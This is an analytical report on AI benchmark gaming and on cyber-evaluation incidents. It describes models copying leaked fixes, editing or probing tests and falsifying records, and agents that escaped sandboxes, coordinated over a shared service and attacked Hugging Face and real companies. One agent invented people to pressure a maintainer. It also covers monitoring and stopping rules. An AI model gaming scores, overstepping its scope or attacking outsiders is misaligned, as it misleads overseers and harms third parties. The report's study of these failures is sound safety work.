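The team also confirmed that the official repair passes all 642 remaining tasks and that an empty submission fails all of them. The second check would have exposed a scorer that rewards an idle entrant, as the Cyber Grand Challenge's did. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, a difference of two tasks, so the full set can no longer separate the leaders. Scores on a subset of 51 hard tasks range more widely, from 52.9% to 98.0%, but each of those tasks is worth about two percentage points.

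### Whether ranked models used the flaws

A benchmark that BenchJack can exploit may still have ranked models correctly. BenchJack is designed to score without solving any tasks, whereas ordinary entrants are asked to solve them and might never look for flaws in the scoring.

CAISI searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating, using a method it describes in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025). Several language models reviewed each log, with a list of known forms of cheating and the intended solution for reference. Each model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted cases that averaged at least 5. People then checked every case of successful gaming. CAISI found that showing the models the intended solution made them better at spotting unintended ones.

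Hamin and Edelman report these lower bounds on the share of runs that succeeded through gaming:

| Benchmark | Form of gaming | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Finding answers online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looking up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or adding code for particular tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (attacks on known weaknesses) | Crashing the server by other means | 4.8% |

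These averages hide differences between models. All five cases in the third row came from one of the five models, o4-mini, which gamed 1% of its 498 tasks this way. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. CAISI reports that every model tried to guess the secret string on at least one Cybench task, but none guessed correctly. Some models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but this had no effect because the scorer restores the tests before marking.

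An audit from April 2026 also found a low rate of cheating. According to the summary in *Every Model Cheats* (2026), in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) models had succeeded by finding published solutions or overwriting tests.

Other audits have found much higher rates, mainly where models could access the official answer. NIST reports that Scale AI had earlier caught models looking up benchmark answers on Hugging Face. Blocking the site lowered performance by about 15%, though it is unclear from NIST's summary whether that figure is for all the questions or only those whose answers were on the site.

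SWE-Bench Pro had a similar leak. Its tasks come from public software projects, so the official repairs are on the internet, and the original task folders also contained them in the stored history of changes. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain had an AI reviewer read 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 without telling the reviewer which had passed. The model had retrieved the official repair in 63% of the successful runs. It found the repair on the web in 57% of all runs and in the stored history in 9%.

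ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026) covers an audit by the company Datacurve. Most models in the audit did not use the stored repairs, but Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 used them in more than 12% of their runs. Those runs accounted for about 18% and 25% of their passes, respectively.

Some models search for leaked answers even when there are none to find. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) removed the later history, blocked the network and gave current coding models 20 difficult tasks. Nearly every model still tried to recover an answer, mostly on the hardest tasks. But Gui's most serious category includes commands that list installed software, which a programmer might run for ordinary reasons. The study is therefore better evidence that models look for leaked answers than of how often they do.

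### How much the leaks changed scores and ranks

Researchers can measure how much a leak adds to a model's score by running the same model with and without the leak. All the results in the table are for SWE-Bench Pro. Jain removed the stored history and restricted internet access, while *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) removed only the history.

| Measured by | Model | Percentage points lost |
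|---|---|---|
| Jain | Composer 2.5 | 20.7 |
| Jain | Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.1 |
| Jain | Claude Opus 4.6 | under 1 |
| *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9 |
| *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 |
| *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* | GPT-5.4 | 3.3 |

The two results for Claude Opus 4.6 conflict. Jain closed off more sources of answers, so his experiment should have shown the larger drop. Different harnesses and instructions may explain the conflict. Jain saw more attempts at gaming when a model was told to keep working without stopping. In the other study, when told to inspect the history, a small Qwen model scored 17 points higher than it did on the cleaned version. A leak's effect on one model in one harness therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect on other models or in other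 harnesses.

Leaks also changed rankings. Jain compared 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark. With the leaks closed, Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting stayed first, but Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last, and Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest setting rose from fifteenth to eighth. Jain's article comes from Cursor, which promotes its own private benchmark and so has an interest in discrediting public ones, but the result reflects badly on Cursor's own model, Composer.

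Superconductor, a company that compares coding agents, reports that its top-ranked agent, which used Grok 4.5, fell to eighth when it could no longer access the official fixes. GPT-5.4, which had not used them, moved into a tie for first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some models had copied solutions.

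Developers have also obtained inflated scores for their own models. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developer claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench, although the model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the stored history. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes a training run whose score on SWE-Bench Pro jumped by 20% over a weekend, enough to top the leaderboard. Staff became suspicious because scores on other benchmarks had not improved, and they found that the model was reading the stored repairs. Comparing scores across benchmarks is an easy first check, though it would miss a model that games all of them.

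Rankings can also be wrong without deliberate gaming. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang describes an earlier audit that added stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified. The new tests caught bugs in the agents' repairs that the original tests had missed, and 24% of the agents on the leaderboard changed rank.

The objection therefore fails for leaked answers, which ranked models have used often enough to change the rankings. It is stronger for the forged test results behind many of BenchJack's perfect scores, because reports of ranked models using them exist but are far rarer. When Dan and colleagues cut off network access, some agents that could no longer download a fix altered the stored software packages their code depended on, or supplied a fake version of one. Neither change appeared in the submitted code.

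### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

Once auditors find gamed runs, they have to decide how to count them. METR measures a model's *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) published three estimates of this horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs.

| Treatment of gamed runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
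|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond what METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR detected gaming more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer.

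How METR counts gamed runs changes the model's rank as well as its score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that a score of 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead of Opus. METR normally counts gamed runs as failures, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark results and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

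Leaving out gamed runs favours entrants that game the hardest tasks. Suppose an entrant honestly solves 45 of 50 short tasks. On 50 long ones, it solves 5, fails 15 and games 30. Its score is 50% if gaming counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. Leaving out the gamed runs gives 71%, because most of the remaining tasks are short. METR had the same difficulty when leaving out gamed runs left it with no data on several informative long tasks.

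Counting gamed runs as failures can underrate a model, because it may copy an answer that it could have worked out. In one of Dan and colleagues' tests, a model copied official repairs from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of those tasks and failed the other 114. Counting all 351 as failures would therefore have understated what the model could do without copying, and counting them all as successes would have overstated it.

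Rerunning the affected tasks with the leak closed gives a better estimate of ability, but it is a weak deterrent, as is restoring Astra's own StarCraft bot. A contest with prizes has more reason to count gamed runs as failures, which CAISI recommends when an entrant breaks a stated rule. Organisers also need to know which flaw to fix before a rerun. GPT-5.6 Sol used different exploits on different tasks, so METR would probably have had to fix those tasks one at a time.

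## Reports of tests that reached real systems

In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol gamed a METR test, which left METR without a reliable score but harmed nobody outside the test. A month later, agents running the same model and an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, while trying to score points in a hacking benchmark. Over the following weeks, Anthropic, Meta and AISI disclosed cases of their own. None of these organisers intended their entrants to attack anyone outside the test.

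### OpenAI's ExploitGym test

The benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, the entrant must exploit a named weakness in an existing program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous activity and gave some agents enough computing power to work for days. It launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

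ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended. They did not mean to include impossible tasks, but it is hard to tell whether a given weakness can be exploited. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks, or 22%. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Impossibility may not fully explain this, because OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to leave their scope the longer they worked.

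OpenAI ran the agents in separate sandboxes that were meant to cut them off from each other and from the internet. But the sandboxes all installed software through one internal service, which could reach the internet. Agents discovered that they could leave messages for each other on this service, and later found flaws in it that let them reach outside systems. METR counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

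The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI would score them. Their instructions said that any method other than exploiting the named weakness would fail. After reading the benchmark's published paper, they concluded that a scorer would check their records for the method they had used. Within hours they had found a way to produce flags without solving the tasks, but they believed these flags would earn nothing. OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so they could have received full marks by submitting them. METR concludes that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

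CAISI advises organisers to enforce every rule they state. This case supports that advice, because the agents went to great lengths to get round a check that did not exist. Dropping the rule instead would have led OpenAI to count the gamed flags and overestimate its models, as it may have done in earlier tests. If at least 30% of the tasks are impossible, about 70 or more of the tasks that OpenAI's models had "solved" must have had no intended solution.

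At Hugging Face, agents ran commands on 41 servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. They also broke into someone else's application on Modal, a cloud platform. That application was another hacking test. Some agents copied private test data from Hugging Face to a public page, which could spoil other contests by giving future entrants the questions. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

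### Warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to stop this. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams saw an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access, in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but those on call advised that it didn't need to be stopped. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, fixed the flaw it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day agents had reached the internet again through a different flaw.

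The leaders who handled the crash did not realize that agents were working together. They treated the crash as a fault in one piece of software, and the repair removed one route without changing what the agents were trying to do. Training had probably strengthened the agents' tendency to probe off-limits systems. When OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the unreleased model, it found that such probing had earned rewards and became more common as training went on. This supports METR's earlier suggestion that models carry such habits over from training.

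Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, after a new alert.

### The limits of METR's inquiry

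Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI, looking mostly at events from 7 to 13 July. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour, how well the safeguards worked or what agents did later inside OpenAI's own network. They could not run the unreleased model, which drove most of the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. METR says the removals did not matter to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

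The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, most of them far too long to read in full. METR therefore gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught the model making errors and uncritically adopting the agents' point of view, and can't rule out that the model misled it on purpose. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the records, apparently as trials.

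These problems affect the finding on motive, which rests on what agents wrote as they worked. Such notes are better evidence than models' later explanations, which proved unreliable in *The Hunger Game Debate*. But OpenAI read much of the same material and put more weight on agents looking for solutions online. Both interpretations could be right, for different agents or on different days. Outsiders also can't judge how clearly OpenAI set the scope because, as Forlini points out, it has not published the instructions.

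### Tests run by Irregular

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports on 141,006 runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Across six of those runs, models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers, had supplied the test environment. According to Anthropic's instructions, everything was simulated and there was no internet connection. But the two companies had misunderstood each other and the connection was open, so the models did not have to break out of the test environment to reach the internet.

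In four of the runs, the invented target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that ran on 15 real computers, including one belonging to a security company. In the remaining run, an unreleased model broke into a third organisation's application.

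The false instructions explain why the models began these attacks, but not why Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real. Mythos 5 also considered that possibility, but convinced itself otherwise. Only the unreleased model stopped when it concluded that the target was real. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure (a fault in what the models were disposed to do). It later changed its view. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* quotes it as also blaming "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. This later explanation fits the Opus 4.7 runs better.

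Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four came from the same partner's tests. Other customers of Irregular had similar incidents. The Record reports that Meta said its model had reached the internet and attacked an outside network because of a misconfigured test. ComplexDiscovery describes a separate case that OpenAI reported on 4 August. Google reportedly had a case in one of Irregular's tests too.

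Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes all the disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario, which Irregular says it fixed before 30 July, but Anthropic describes three different scenarios. The two companies may be using the word "scenario" differently, but The Record notes that Irregular has not said how many incidents there were. If Irregular is right about the common cause, the reports from several laboratories are evidence of one fault at a shared supplier rather than independent failures.

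### AISI's 122 runs

AISI deliberately connected its test to the open internet to see what seven models could do with the resources of a human attacker. It too had switched off the developers' filters. In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but it says that in several cases people's vigilance, rather than any technical barrier, prevented it.

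The task was again partly at fault. Some runs had misconfigured instructions, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within its scope. AISI does not think this fully explains the behavior, because agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions. AISI had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed that models with safety training would not need to be told.

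The organisers took very different lengths of time to notice what had happened:

| Test | Attacks on outsiders began | Organisers noticed | Those affected heard | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic (first three incidents) | April | 23–24 July | From 27 July | 30 July |
| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | Before publication | August |

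AISI's general security monitoring caught unusual traffic, and staff ended every run within an hour. Anthropic's earliest case went unnoticed for about three months. The two victims Anthropic had managed to contact by 30 July had not noticed it either.

### What the organisers changed

**Network access.** OpenAI says it now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet even indirectly, apart from a controlled service that supplies stored pages for particular needs. Two layers enforce this, so one flaw should not be enough to let a test reach the internet. The arrangement is still less strict than the complete physical separation in DARPA's 2016 final. AISI now requires its evaluators to justify internet access, which used to be the default. Anthropic now requires outside partners to meet set conditions before they test unreleased models without safeguards. This most directly addresses what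 went wrong at Irregular, where each company could assume the other had checked the connection.

**Monitoring.** OpenAI had programs that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. It now requires this monitoring for every test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. OpenAI says the current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic for future incidents, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from this one. Anthropic has added a program that checks for misconduct in real time. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a version for training, modified so that models don't learn to evade it.

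**Solvable tasks.** AISI is adding checks that each task is correctly specified and that entrants can solve it by the intended route. The surest check is to run a working solution, as Dan and colleagues did with the official repairs for their coding tasks. In hacking, requiring a working solution would exclude tasks nobody has yet solved, which are the ones that best separate the strongest models. OpenAI has concentrated on how models respond to broken tasks, and is rewarding them in training for reporting the problem, asking for help or stopping. Anthropic now tests models before release on a misconfigured hacking task that has no permitted solution. Its earlier checks had given no warning of misconduct this serious.

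**Stopping rules.** When OpenAI's monitors raise a severe alarm, the staff on call must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the default was the opposite, and the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Half an hour is still a long time for these agents. On 11 July, they shared Hugging Face's passwords with each other only 29 minutes after their decisive upload to the site. OpenAI is also working on automatic shutdown for cases where nobody responds. Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on the day it found the first suspicious records. Reuters reported on 31 August that Anthropic had resumed external cyber tests after several weeks, while some high-risk training remained on hold.

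**Notice to those affected** has changed least. OpenAI's plan specifies who decides whether to notify outsiders but sets no deadline. Anthropic took three days to contact the organisations after identifying the incidents. AISI worked with GitHub, the site that hosts the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and warn the users the agents had approached. A deadline counted from the first credible sign of a break-in would help victims more than one counted from the end of an investigation, because stolen passwords remain useful until someone changes them.

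By September the laboratories described this work as unfinished. Anthropic wrote that it was still difficult to reliably find the most worrying behaviour before release, and that monitoring becomes harder as models improve.

### FrontierCyber

Irregular also designed FrontierCyber, a hacking benchmark that uses real targets, dated snapshots and partial credit. Real targets make the results more relevant to actual security, and organisers don't have to invent companies whose names may already belong to somebody. But real targets also make it harder for an entrant to tell the test from the outside world, which was already a problem with fictional ones. The design therefore depends heavily on a closed network and a clearly stated scope.

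A dated snapshot gives every entrant the same version of the software, so organisers can compare results and work out which weaknesses were public at the time. If the snapshot is a separate copy, attacking it doesn't affect the live system. But organisers still need a way to report new flaws to the software's maintainers, as in the AI Cyber Challenge.

Partial credit could reduce the kind of pressure to cheat seen in ExploitGym, where an agent with an impossible task had nothing to gain from honest work. An entrant that gets halfway would earn some points. But each intermediate step needs its own scorer, which may have flaws, and partial credit would not restrain an agent that still pursues the remaining points.

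### How often tests reach real systems

Incident reports show that a test can reach real systems, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens. AISI's figures give a rate of 8% of runs, and Anthropic's first review gives 0.004%. AISI ran one hard challenge with internet access, while Anthropic searched a large collection of runs, most of which may have given the model little reason to look outside the test. Anthropic's later search of 481 million transcripts found one more incident, which makes the rate look thousands of times lower still, although the models had not become any safer.

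Even within one test, the share of agents that attacked a real system depends on which agents are counted. The 700 that attacked Hugging Face were at most a few per cent of those OpenAI launched, but METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board around the time of the attack joined in. Those agents were reading each other's messages, so their attacks are closer to one event than to hundreds of independent ones. At AISI, 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs went out of scope, against 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These runs were not all independent either, because some later agents had found and reused accounts that an earlier one left behind, so the comparison between the models is less reliable than it looks.

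All these counts also leave out incidents that nobody noticed, and organisers who have not searched their records have nothing to report. Researchers can count every attempt in a laboratory experiment, but the gaming rates they measure depend heavily on the set-up, and most of that gaming harmed nobody outside the test.

A better estimate would come from repeating such a test many times on a closed network with an imitation of the outside world, changing one condition at a time. OpenAI has begun something similar. In preliminary experiments, its models were more than 100 times less likely to attack off-limits systems when they ran with the harness and standing instructions that customers get. That effect is much larger than the one METR saw from asking o3 not to cheat, but OpenAI changed the harness and the instructions together, so it isn't clear which of them helped. The ratio also doesn't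 show how often the attacks still happen, because a fall from 50% to 0.5% and a fall from 1% to 0.01% are both hundredfold. If tens of thousands of agents were running at once, a rate of 0.5% would still mean at least a hundred of them attacking off-limits systems.
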